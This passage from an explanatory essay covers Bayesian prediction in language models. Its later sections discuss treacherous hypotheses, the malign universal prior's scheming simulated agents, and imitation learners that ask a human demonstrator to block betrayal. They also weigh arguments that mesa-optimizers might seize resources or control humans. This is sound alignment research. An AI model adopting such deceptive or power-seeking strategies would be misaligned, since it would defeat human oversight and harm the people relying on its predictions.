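Mamba is a newer recurrent design in which the input controls what is kept in memory. The LSTM results help explain Mikulik and colleagues' success with LSTMs. These networks do well when a few running counts or a list of used items summarises the data, but they did poorly here when every step also required moving probability between hidden states. A companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), attributes the difference to the ability to route information by content. Its general account of how training produces this ability rests partly on conjectures.

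When the sequences were 2.5 times as long as in training, the better transformer's error rose to 0.029 bits. The network probably learned something that closely matches a step-by-step algorithm only at familiar lengths. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth rise in error, with no jump at the training length, as strong evidence that it learned the algorithm itself. But an exact step-by-step calculation would have no error at any length, and even a slightly inaccurate one would usually not get steadily worse, because new observations tend to reduce the effect of old mistakes.

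### Training on random programs

The exact answer takes little computation in all these tasks, but it is uncomputable for the universal prior, which Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to amortise in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated training data by running programs on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and trained networks to predict the output. The results suggest that such data help networks learn prediction strategies that work for many kinds of pattern.

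There is no exact universal forecast to compare these networks with, so the experiment supports a claim about breadth but does not measure how far the networks are from the ideal predictor.

### Testing language models with coin tosses

For a language model trained on text, the prior is unknown, so Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a test that works with any prior under which the order of the data is irrelevant. After 1, 1, 1, 0 from the two-coin drawer, the exact forecast of heads is 0.686. Suppose the forecaster now generates a toss from this forecast and adds it to the data as if it were real. If the toss is heads, the next forecast rises to 0.717, and if it is tails, the forecast falls to 0.619. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

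0.686 × 0.717 + 0.314 × 0.619 = 0.686

so invented data do not move the forecast on average. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale, and Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property.

The paper uses a drug trial to show why this property matters. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the rest before deciding whether to stop the trial early. If the model lacks the property, its predictions can shift as it reads the results it has simulated, and can depend on the order in which it simulates them.

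Falck and colleagues gave language models a series of real observations, such as coin tosses, and had them generate many continuations. They compared the average of later generated values with the average of the first, and tested whether the correlation between two generated values is the same however far apart they are. They also tested whether the spread between continuations, which reflects the model's uncertainty about the coin, shrinks at the right rate as the model sees more real tosses.

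The models were Llama 2, Mistral and several OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. After 50 real tosses, most models passed the first two checks on continuations of 25 tosses, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent on continuations of 100 tosses. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on written descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. On the third check, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

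Long continuations are a harsh test of an approximation. A model with a 1% chance per toss of slipping into some other pattern does so at least once in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations. Falck and colleagues make this point too, and so restrict most of their checks to short continuations.

The test also assumes that the order of the data should not matter. That is true of real coin tosses, but language models learn from text that includes "random" sequences made up by people, who tend to avoid long runs. A Bayesian forecaster that gave some weight to the possibility that a person made up the sequence would fail the test without making any error. The results count against the claim that these models reason like a statistician with a simple coin model. They do not rule out Bayesian inference over some broader set of hypotheses, but that possibility is hard to test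 because nobody has specified the set.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that sensitivity to order is a matter of degree. They measure each violation by the extra log loss it causes. For example, if the exact probability of heads is 0.686 but a model forecasts 0.66 for one ordering of the tosses and 0.71 for another, each error adds about 0.0015 nats. In their experiments, the models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to that of the best-fitting single hypothesis, especially when there was little data. They attribute the sensitivity to the part of the network that encodes each token's position. The average extra loss can be low even if the error on a rare ordering is large, so this reply is more reassuring about typical forecasts than about the worst ones.

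*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that in tests with coin flips, language models often start with a poor prior, such as an unjustified preference for one side, but then update broadly as Bayes' rule requires. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, the flips still affected the models' predictions more than the statement did. The paper attributes most of the remaining error to the prior.

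In *BayesBench* (2026), a model sees up to 100 coin tosses, one per turn, and predicts the next toss after each. The Bayesian reference starts from a flat prior, so after 75 heads in 100 tosses it gives heads a probability of 76/102, or 0.745. Most models' predictions moved in the right direction as tosses accumulated, but smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. A poor prior cannot fully explain the larger models' overconfidence, because any reasonable prior over the coin's bias has little influence after 100 tosses.

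The form of the question may be one source of the departure from Bayesian predictions. The prompt asks the model to predict the next flip, and the test uses the model's probability of answering "heads" as its forecast. A model that has learned to give the best answer would say "heads" almost every time once heads is more likely, as would a person betting on each toss. This explanation also fits Falck and colleagues' suggestion that instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests, may have made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at their test than GPT-3. A tuned model's output is partly a choice of answer, and such tests cannot easily separate that choice from a forecast.

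### How partial rules add up to an answer

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) compute answers to short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", without comparing those answers with a Bayesian reference. To find which components matter, they replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. In the smaller Llama 3 model, the correct answer emerges in the second half of the layers, where about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of them, are enough to produce it.

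Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these important neurons to simple rules that a person can describe. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to whether a number is even, to its last digit or to a range of inputs. No single rule gives the answer, which the model reaches by adding up the neurons' contributions.

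A simplified version with three rules shows how this works for 226 − 68. Suppose the possible answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, and each rule adds 5 to the score of every answer that fits it:

1. The answer is between 150 and 180.
2. The answer ends in 8, because 16 − 8 = 8.
3. The answer is between 140 and 165.

Only 158 fits all three rules, so its score is 15. Eighteen other numbers, such as 157 and 168, fit two rules and score 10. A language model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. This gives 158 a probability of 89% and every other number at most 1%. Without the third rule, 158, 168 and 178 tie at 26% each, so the remaining rules narrow down the answer but don't determine it.

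Nikankin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they switched off all the neurons of one rule type. Accuracy on the sums to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum than when they switched off the same number of neurons from unrelated rules. The sums the model got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less total support, so the mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. In Pythia, the rules appeared gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

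Later work partly supports this picture. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the rough size of the sum, another computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. But that same year, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a more orderly mechanism for addition in three models, including GPT-J. The models represent a number partly as positions on several circles, such as one that repeats every ten, and add by combining the angles, like adding hours on a clock. Some of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe may be parts of such a mechanism.

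It is unclear how far the finding applies to the leading commercial models of 2026, because Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024 and outsiders cannot examine the newer models' neurons. The newer models' high scores in mathematics do not settle the question, because they can write out a long calculation or run code. A model can follow the schoolbook method digit by digit in its chain of thought even if it uses heuristics to compute each digit. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that their models process a number such as 226 as one token, and that models that process each digit separately might work differently.

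### The same forecasts from different calculations

The findings about arithmetic and Bayesian forecasts are compatible. In a corpus where most calculations are correct, the posterior predictive after "226 − 68 =" puts nearly all its probability on 158. A network that reaches 158 by adding up partial rules therefore nearly matches the Bayesian prediction without weighing any hypotheses about what produced the text.

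Adding scores can be exact Bayesian inference if the clues are independent, as with the single unit that identified the biased coin. The arithmetic rules are not independent because the ranges 150 to 180 and 140 to 165 overlap, so adding both contributions counts some evidence twice. Training can adjust the size of each contribution to make the total right for common sums, but the same adjustment may be wrong for other sums.

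One of Agarwal and colleagues' experiments shows that matching Bayesian inference on familiar inputs is weak evidence of how a network calculates its answers. They trained a version of their hidden-state transformer without attention in the top two layers. Both this version and the full transformer looked Bayesian at the training length of 20 observations, where the reduced version's uncertainty was off by only 0.0016 bits. On sequences of 50, its error was 1.79 bits, on a scale where the greatest possible uncertainty is 2.32 bits. The full transformer's error at that length was 0.029 bits.

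Evidence about the calculation itself has to come from testing the network on unfamiliar inputs, or from changing something inside it and checking that its forecasts change as Bayes' rule predicts. Mikulik, Shai, Agarwal and their colleagues have gathered some such evidence for the small tasks, or at least shown that the network contains the right information. But in most of those tasks a few numbers, such as two counts or the probabilities of five hidden states, summarise everything relevant in the data. Nobody knows of such a summary for the forty articles about the drug, let alone for a whole corpus. So even if a language model predicts the next article well, accurate tracking of five hidden states in a small task is weak evidence that the model weighs the hypothesis that the manufacturer paid for the articles.

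## Would an exact Bayesian predictor contain goal-directed parts?

A trained network's predictions might differ from the Bayesian answer in ways that serve some goal. We need to know what exact inference would do with the same data to determine how much of that danger comes from approximation.

A goal-directed subsystem selects outputs for their effects. Exact inference seems to rule out such subsystems, because the hypotheses, the prior and the data fully determine every forecast, and no step in the calculation selects among outputs.

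This is true of the averaging, but the hypotheses also make forecasts. Suppose one hypothesis is a program that simulates a world, and the bits it prints depend on what someone in that world decides. The decision then enters the average with the program's posterior weight, so the correct prediction includes that person's influence.

Evidence cannot rule out a treacherous program while it predicts well. Bayes' rule changes the odds between two hypotheses only by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the data. If an honest program and a treacherous one make identical forecasts for a million words and differ on the next, the odds between them after those million words are still the prior odds. The answer therefore depends on the prior weight of treacherous programs.

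### Ten extra bits

Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on the Scientist AI that this weight is small. A theory that explains the data and also contains instructions for pursuing a goal needs more bits than the explanation alone, and their prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit. If the instructions take 10 bits, the theory's prior probability falls by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. Ten bits is very little for an agent, so the reduction could be much larger.

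A factor of 1,024 is enough to protect some forecasts but not others. Suppose the plain theory assigns an accident a probability of one in a million, while the agentic theory assigns it a probability of 1 to scare people away from a project. The weighted average is about 0.00098, nearly a thousand times too high. If the plain theory had assigned a probability of 50%, the same interference would have moved the forecast by only 0.05 percentage points.

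The number of agentic theories also matters. There are 1,024 strings of 10 bits, and if each encoded a different goal, the agentic theories would together have as much weight as the plain one. But they probably wouldn't all shift a given forecast in the same direction.

The calculation also assumes that an agentic theory is a plain theory with an agent added. An older argument about the universal prior challenges this assumption.

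### Agents that come free with a simple world

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the argument in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* Mark Xu later expanded it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate whole worlds with simple laws. The universal prior gives them substantial weight because they are short, and it has no penalty for running a long time.
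2. In some of these worlds, intelligent life evolves. The program needs no extra bits to describe the inhabitants or their aims, because they result from the laws.
3. To be a hypothesis about a string of data, the program also needs a rule for reading bits out of its world, such as the state of one location at regular intervals. Shorter rules have more weight, and the inhabitants can work out which rules are short.
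4. The inhabitants realise that people in other worlds may base decisions on the universal prior. They can influence those decisions by controlling the locations that the short rules read.
5. A single wrong bit would eliminate their program, so they predict what such a person would observe and write exactly that.
6. When a decision matters enough to them, they write whatever bits would lead the person to act as they want.

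A comment under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* retells the argument from the inhabitants' point of view. Their civilisation lasts a very long time, spreads through its universe and discovers that the universe's physics is extremely simple in a particular computational model. They come to believe they live in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior.

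The honest program has to simulate physics and also find the corpus in the simulated world. To find it, the program has to specify the planet, the century, the computers, and how electric charges on a chip represent letters. Researchers call this translation a bridge rule. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) suggests that specifying the bridge rule probably takes more bits than specifying the laws of physics.

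The inhabitants can make their own bridge rule short by writing in an easy place to find. They still have to choose whom to imitate. If they write predictions for 2^600 possible users in separate places, the reading rule needs 600 more bits to pick out one of them. But they can save bits by ignoring users whose decisions don't matter, whereas the honest program has to pick out our corpus from everything in its universe. The following lengths are invented to show how the comparison works:

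| Part of the program | Honest program (bits) | Program with scheming inhabitants (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of the world | 400 | 400 |
| Finding and reading the data | 1,000 | 100 |
| Picking out one target | 0 | 600 |
| Describing the agents | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,100 |

With these numbers, the prior favours the scheming program by a factor of 2^300. If picking out the target took 1,000 bits instead of 600, the prior would favour the honest program by a factor of 2^100. Nobody can estimate the real lengths to within a few hundred bits, so the argument makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that the universal prior is malign, but doesn't prove that it is.

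The 10-bit calculation is also inconclusive. It is correct when an agentic theory is the honest theory plus an extra part, but Christiano's agents add no length to the theory that contains them, which is a different theory and might be shorter overall. The Scientist AI's theories would have the same problem if their language were general enough to describe a simulated world and a rule for reading data from it.

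### Replies to Christiano's argument

Michael Cohen, who has worked on the safety of idealised Bayesian agents, argues that the honest program should usually be shorter than a treacherous one. His reason, given in the 2021 discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, is that a treacherous program must compute the truth and also determine when to depart from it. The part that computes the truth is itself a program, and it seems that it must be simpler than the whole.

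Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the program that contains it, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. For example, the inhabitants' brains might contain an excellent method of prediction that would take billions of bits to write out, while the laws that led to those brains take only 400. One could try to find that method and use it in the honest program, but Christiano thinks this is the hard part. He also suggests that the treacherous program could infer the truth from less data by replacing our crude simplicity prior with a better one.

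Another objection is that the inhabitants might be unable to understand the universal prior well enough to manipulate it, because they live inside a program and no program can compute that prior. According to a reply under *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency, so understanding a predictor well enough to manipulate it may take much less computing power than running it. This seems right for ordinary prediction methods. But nobody in a computable world can use the universal prior exactly, so the inhabitants would have to target people who use approximations.

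Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, suggested a different prior, which draws the laws of the world from the universal prior but the bridge rule from random machines with many internal states. A long bridge rule would then lower an honest hypothesis's prior probability only slightly, as long as the rule was easy to compute, and the inhabitants would lose the advantage of a short one. Christiano was doubtful, because the prior has other predictable flaws and an attacker needs only one. Kosoy answered that most flaws would help honest and treacherous hypotheses about equally.

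She had also suggested that if our physics were much easier to compress as part of a malign simulation, we would probably be living in one and would have bigger problems than AI risk. She later marked this as a mistake. Christiano objected that the argument assumes the prior we write down very closely matches what we really believe. A formula can assign a strange hypothesis high probability without giving anyone a good reason to believe it.

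Researchers also disagree about whether this would be a failure of outer alignment (giving a system the right objective) or inner alignment (training a system that pursues the objective it was given). *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* treats the malign prior as an inner alignment problem. John Wentworth, commenting under *Formal inner alignment prospectus*, argues that the malign agents are only a sign that we have specified the wrong target. Wentworth's description fits an exact predictor better. Extra computation would not bring the answer closer to what we wanted, because a predictor that matched the universal prior more closely would reproduce the malign agents' steering more faithfully.

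The argument about the universal prior is weaker when the hypotheses are settings of a network's weights. A network of fixed size cannot simulate a world for billions of years before predicting a word, so agents cannot arise as a by-product of such a simulation. Some settings might still compute plans and make deliberately misleading predictions, and exact inference would include them in its average. How common these settings are among those that fit a corpus is an empirical question about networks, which can't be settled by reasoning about the universal prior.

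### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

One can also leave the treacherous hypotheses in the posterior and prevent them from acting alone. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a system that learns to imitate a person, whom they call the demonstrator. Its hypotheses are possible descriptions of how this person acts. At each step, the imitator does the following:

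1. It updates its posterior using only actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. The number α is a small cut-off.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

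Suppose the demonstrator calls heads or tails by tossing one of the coins from the drawer, and has so far called 1, 1, 1, 0. With α = 0.1, the imitator keeps both coins. The lower of the two coins' probabilities is 0.5 for heads and 0.2 for tails, so the imitator calls heads 50% of the time, calls tails 20% and asks the demonstrator the remaining 30%. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the biased coin's weight is about 0.0002, so the imitator drops that coin and no longer needs to ask.

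This rule limits the harm a treacherous hypothesis can cause. If the true hypothesis gives a harmful action a probability of one in a million, the imitator takes that action on its own with at most that probability, as long as it has kept the true hypothesis. A treacherous hypothesis can still lower the probability of the right action, but this makes the imitator ask the demonstrator, whose answer then counts against the treacherous hypothesis. The ordinary posterior predictive lacks this protection because it averages the hypotheses instead of requiring them to agree.

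Write w for the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator keeps the true hypothesis at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, that is 99%. They also prove that, with A possible actions,

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ over all steps ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, which is weaker than limiting the number of questions. For example, if the imitator asked at step t with probability 1/√t, the cubes would never add up to more than about 2.6, but it would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop asking. The theorem still guarantees that questions become rarer in the long run.

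The bound is also extremely large, at about 5 × 10^19 with two actions and the values above. The imitator could ask at every step, for longer than any real system will run, and still satisfy it. Since α must be smaller than w, the bound grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

In practice, the method may need far fewer questions. The paper's toy example is a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. She decides which of four features, such as a Michelin star, each restaurant should have. A hypothesis assigns a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 to each pair of client and feature, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, hypotheses. A client quits if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes.

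Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Three-eighths of the steps involved a restaurant request, and the imitator asked a question on about 4% of those steps. If all hypotheses had equal prior weight, the theorem's bound would be about 2 × 10^50. But none of the toy hypotheses was treacherous, so the result does not show how many questions treacherous ones would cause.

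Under another theorem, events that are unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts, provided the imitator keeps the true hypothesis and the world responds in the same way to both. Such a guarantee would be useful for preventing disasters, but the bound is again weak. With w = 0.001, α = 0.00001 and two actions, it guarantees nothing even for a single step unless the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about 10^−1,500,000. All the safety results also require the true demonstrator to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings.

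### Could the number of questions be astronomical?

Christiano's objection in the discussion thread suggests that a better proof alone would not solve the problem. Suppose there are N equally probable hypotheses, one true and the rest treacherous, and each treacherous one is wrong on only one decision, different for each. Each question then eliminates only one hypothesis, so the imitator has to ask about N times. Since the true hypothesis has probability w = 1/N, the number of questions grows as 1/w in the worst case. Christiano thought that w was probably below 2^(−10^14), in which case the imitator could need more than 2^(10^14) questions.

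Cohen agreed about the worst case but thought it would not apply at the start. Most wrong hypotheses predict badly, and he expected each early observation to rule out at least half of those with more prior weight than the truth. At that rate, the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the truth's prior weight. Eventually most of the remaining rivals would be competent treacherous hypotheses, and the number of questions would depend on the ratio of their total weight to the truth's.

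That ratio could still be enormous. Christiano noted that if a hypothesis takes a trillion bits to write, an honest one could easily need 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. The lengths would differ by only one part in ten billion, but the ratio would be 2^100, or about 10^30. Cohen replied that one question is enough to interrupt a treacherous hypothesis, however much weight it has. Christiano answered that if treacherous hypotheses can be 100 bits shorter, there are probably about 2^100 of them, since adding meaningless bits to a short one produces many variants.

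Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether treacherous hypotheses would spread out their betrayals. Cohen argued that all of them would benefit from exhausting the demonstrator's patience, but none has a reason to sacrifice itself for the others. He therefore expected many to choose the same especially valuable moments, so that one question to the demonstrator would eliminate them together. Christiano expected competent hypotheses to avoid moments when others were likely to trigger a question. Neither gave a formal proof, and the answer depends on what such agents would know about each other.

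Kosoy sketched a simpler rule for a deterministic demonstrator who chooses between 0 and 1. Let ε be an upper limit on the total prior weight of treacherous hypotheses, and δ a lower limit on the prior weight of the true one. The predictor discards hypotheses with prior weight below δ and any that have made a mistake. It then adds up the weight of the remaining hypotheses that predict each answer. If one answer's total exceeds the other's by more than ε, the treacherous hypotheses cannot have changed the result, so the predictor gives that answer. It also answers if the remaining hypotheses all agree. Otherwise, it queries the demonstrator.

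At first, each question removes about half the remaining weight. Once that weight is close to ε, each question still removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. The number of questions is therefore roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, this is a little over 100. Christiano accepted that the sketch settled the count for deterministic demonstrators. He expected something like (ε/δ)² for random ones, because small shifts in their behaviour are hard to detect. But he thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2^100 or more. A number that large would bring back the original problem, since it depends on the same unknown weights as the argument about the universal prior.

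### Competence or unlimited computation?

Christiano also argued that training a network resembles looking for the single most probable hypothesis, and that efficient methods will probably run only one hypothesis most of the time. He said that keeping enough hypotheses to detect a disagreement could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ.

In the same thread, Cohen argued that if perfect Bayesians had no problem with treacherous hypotheses but neural networks did, greater intelligence would make the problem go away. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", replied that the safety would come from an inefficient training process, which considers a huge number of hypotheses and tracks how well each one does. Exact inference takes so much computation that, however much computing power is available, developers would rather use something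 more efficient, such as stochastic gradient descent.

Cohen answered with a thought experiment about a learner that never generates obviously wrong hypotheses. Its posterior is almost the same as the exact one, so it should be about equally safe while using much less computation. A learner that overlooks plausible hypotheses could become unsafe, but it would also predict less well. On this view, exact Bayesian predictors are safe because they predict well, and unlimited computation is just one way to achieve that.

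Hubinger thought this was a good point but doubted that real training would work that well. Gradient descent finds whichever well-performing model is easiest to reach, and does not produce a ranked list of alternative models whose differing predictions could trigger a question. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different starting points and comparing them, but Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to make highly correlated errors.

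Cohen objected that human-level science requires considering several explanations at once, so a learner that stopped at the easiest one would never reach human level. Hubinger answered that a trained model can consider several explanations even if the training process does not, just as evolution produced scientists without doing science. Gradient descent might find a single model that evaluates many hypotheses about the world when it runs. That model might be excellent at science, but gradient descent would not have compared it with an equally capable model that had different aims.

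Cohen's argument is convincing for a learner whose posterior is close to the exact one, but less so for one that only predicts well on its training data. For example, the generative flow network that missed the fair coin would never ask a question if used as an imitator, because it would have no second hypothesis that could give a different prediction. Even an exact posterior would need the rule about asking, since an exact predictor with a malign prior would include the treacherous hypotheses in its average.

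## How could limited computation give rise to goal-directed parts?

A network that cannot compute the Bayesian sum has to predict with a method that needs less computation, and gradient descent finds that method without anyone specifying it. There are four arguments that the method could include a learned search with a goal of its own. A search for a good prediction is harmless in itself, so each argument also needs a reason why the search would score possible outputs by their effects.

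### A short search can replace a long table

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training puts pressure on networks to compress. Applied to a predictor, the argument runs:

1. Predicting well on a varied task takes a long and complicated list of responses.
2. Training favours networks that produce those responses from a short description.
3. A search procedure can be a short description of a long list of responses.
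4. Training on varied tasks therefore favours networks that search.

In their maze example, listing every turn of the route through one long maze can take more bits than writing a program that finds a route through any maze. A training process that favors short descriptions might therefore produce the general program even if the training data contains only one maze.

Suppose a predictor is trained on drawings of mazes on a six-by-six grid, each followed by the shortest route, written by an expert solver. Each of the 36 cells is open or blocked, so there are 2^36, or about 69 billion, layouts. A lookup table built from a million training mazes would contain only about one new maze in 69,000. Breadth-first search handles every layout in a few lines of code. It labels the exit 0, every open cell next to it 1, every unlabelled open cell next to those 2, and so on. The shortest route from the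 entrance always steps to a cell with a lower label.

The rounds of labelling have to happen one after another, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A corridor that snakes back and forth through the grid can be 20 steps long. If each layer does one round, a 12-layer network cannot label the entrance of such a maze. A method that needs fewer rounds first lists all pairs of cells one step apart, then finds pairs up to two steps apart by looking for a cell in the middle, then up to four, then eight. Five rounds cover every shortest route in the grid, but each round checks 36³, or 46,656, combinations of cells.

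| Method | Description | Rounds in sequence | Result on a new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Up to 69 billion entries | 1 | Correct only if stored |
| Breadth-first search | A few lines | 20 or more | Correct |
| Doubling | A few lines | 5 | Correct, with more work per round |
| Step towards the exit | One line | 1 | Fails at dead ends |

On a 100-by-100 grid, a snaking corridor can be more than 5,000 steps long. Even a method that doubles the path length it covers each round would have to check 10^12 combinations in each of 13 rounds. For such mazes, a network would have to use heuristics or write out the search in a chain of thought.

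Hubinger and colleagues also use a toy model to show why search is more useful when problems are more varied. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate responses. Suppose training supplies 10,000 bits, which can be used either to tune the responses to each kind of problem or to build a search that contributes 10 bits to whichever problem comes up. Tuning is better with 100 kinds of problem, because each kind gets 100 bits, but search is better with 10,000 kinds, because tuning then gives each kind only 1 bit.

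*Institutional AI* (2026) uses this reasoning to call mesa-optimization likely in capable systems, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends it to next-word prediction. Hubinger and colleagues were more cautious. They expected most networks of the time to consist of tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. They also said that the toy model made many questionable assumptions.

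The best reply is that a network can do something between a table and a search. The toy model assumes that each kind of problem needs completely different responses, which rules out a heuristic that helps with thousands of problems at once. The language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied used overlapping heuristics of this kind to do arithmetic. Gradient descent also has to reach a search by small steps that each lower the loss. That is plausible for the maze, since a network that carries out three rounds of labelling already solves the shortest mazes. Other kinds of search may not lower the loss until most of their parts are in place.

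Even a network that runs breadth-first search on every maze has no goal in the relevant sense. It ranks routes by length because the solver it was trained to predict does. If that solver always turned left, the same training would produce a network that predicts left turns. Compression gives the network no reason to rank its predictions by how they affect whoever reads them.

One argument for the missing step, which Cohen and Hutter reconstruct from a 2019 post by David Krueger in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, again appeals to compression. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so a network trained to imitate people might learn the simpler one. The best possible way to achieve almost anything might involve seizing control of resources first. Cohen and Hutter answer that no person in the training data has ever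 taken over the world to be sure of finishing a task, so this kind of planning describes the data badly. A network capable of such planning should also be able to distinguish it from what people do. In the maze, the likely mistake is much smaller, with the network predicting the shortest route where a real person would have got lost. This biases the forecast but doesn't steer anyone.

### Choosing what to compute

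A predictor with little time also has to select which calculations are worth doing. In the cryptography primer that prints a product followed by its prime factors, a guess spread evenly over the 24 candidate primes after the number 8,633 has a loss of about 3.2 nats on the next word. Up to 24 trial divisions reduce that loss to zero. After a 617-digit product, trial division would use all the available time without finding a factor.

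Choosing between calculations is called metareasoning. A heuristic such as "try dividing if the number has fewer than ten digits" can do it. A more flexible controller would estimate how much each possible calculation would improve the prediction, then run the best one. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) predicts that such a controller will beat any fixed schedule with the same total budget, especially when some steps are much harder than others. This is a hypothesis for future experiments, and it concerns agents that also choose what to observe and do.

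Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness* that even an AI built only to answer questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". To give very good answers, it would have to choose efficient strategies, acquire information and improve its own code. He suggested that people overlook this because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't notice wanting anything, but has relied on a highly developed brain and a carefully made watch. Yudkowsky allowed that one could quibble about the word "goal", but thought that such an AI had to contain powerful optimisation, whatever it was called, and that this was dangerous to be around.

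Cohen and Hutter restate this as the "attention director" argument, for a system that imitates people:

1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention.
3. Those decisions have to serve a goal, which is an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve after taking control of humanity and its resources.
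5. The part that directs attention will recognise this and take control.

They reject the last two steps. Making an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, so a plan to gather resources would come too late to help. They put more weight on a second argument, which concerns the model the attention director needs to predict the effects of its choices. A narrow model covers only effects on the computation, for example that checking small primes first gives a better answer. A wide model also covers how running one calculation instead of another could affect the world outside the computer. Engineers build computers so that an ordinary calculation has no such outside effects before it finishes. The narrow model therefore explains all the effects of the director's past choices so far, and it is simpler.

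Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model adds complexity even if the network already knows a great deal about the world, including computers. Their reason is that a description of the world contains only the choice the director actually made. To compare options, the director also needs a rule for what would have happened under each of the others.

This reply is convincing for a predictor trained only on fixed text, although it relies on a preference for simplicity that nobody has measured in trained networks. The reply is weaker if later training rewards a system for results in the world, because the system then gets feedback on the effects of its outputs. Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to such systems. They think highly capable agents that plan over the long term could well cause human extinction.

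A goal of accuracy would also become dangerous if it covered future predictions as well as the present one. Bengio and colleagues note that a system maximising its long-term accuracy might act to make the world more predictable. Log loss on a fixed text does not reward this, since a worse prediction now cannot make later text easier to predict. The attention director argument therefore makes a good case for goal-directed choices among calculations, but not for choosing outputs by their effects.

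*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and four co-authors, takes a similar middle position. It argues that a predictor that manages its own resources badly will lose to a more agent-like competitor, but that a predictor can also use planning to manage them. Such a predictor would be a mesa-optimizer "in some capacity", and the paper describes aligning its objective with accurate prediction as potentially achievable.

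### Simulating someone who plans

Learning to predict people could also lead a network to plan. In January 2023, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that a system able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning (working out which actions would achieve a given end) must have that ability somewhere inside it. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a system able to reason about optimisers could probably reuse the same machinery to optimise.

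Yudkowsky's post argues only for the ability. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, the "rational subroutine" argument adds that this part of the network will discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and will therefore do so. They object that a planning procedure takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and returns a plan. Suppose the network is predicting a buyer who wants to order computers, and its planning procedure returns a series of emails. No computers arrive unless something sends the emails. The plan would take effect by itself only if the available actions were changes to the predictor's own memory, and predicting a person never requires a plan of that kind.

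They add that people plan well but a bit lazily, so a network that predicts people doesn't need the extreme kind of planning that would use every available resource.

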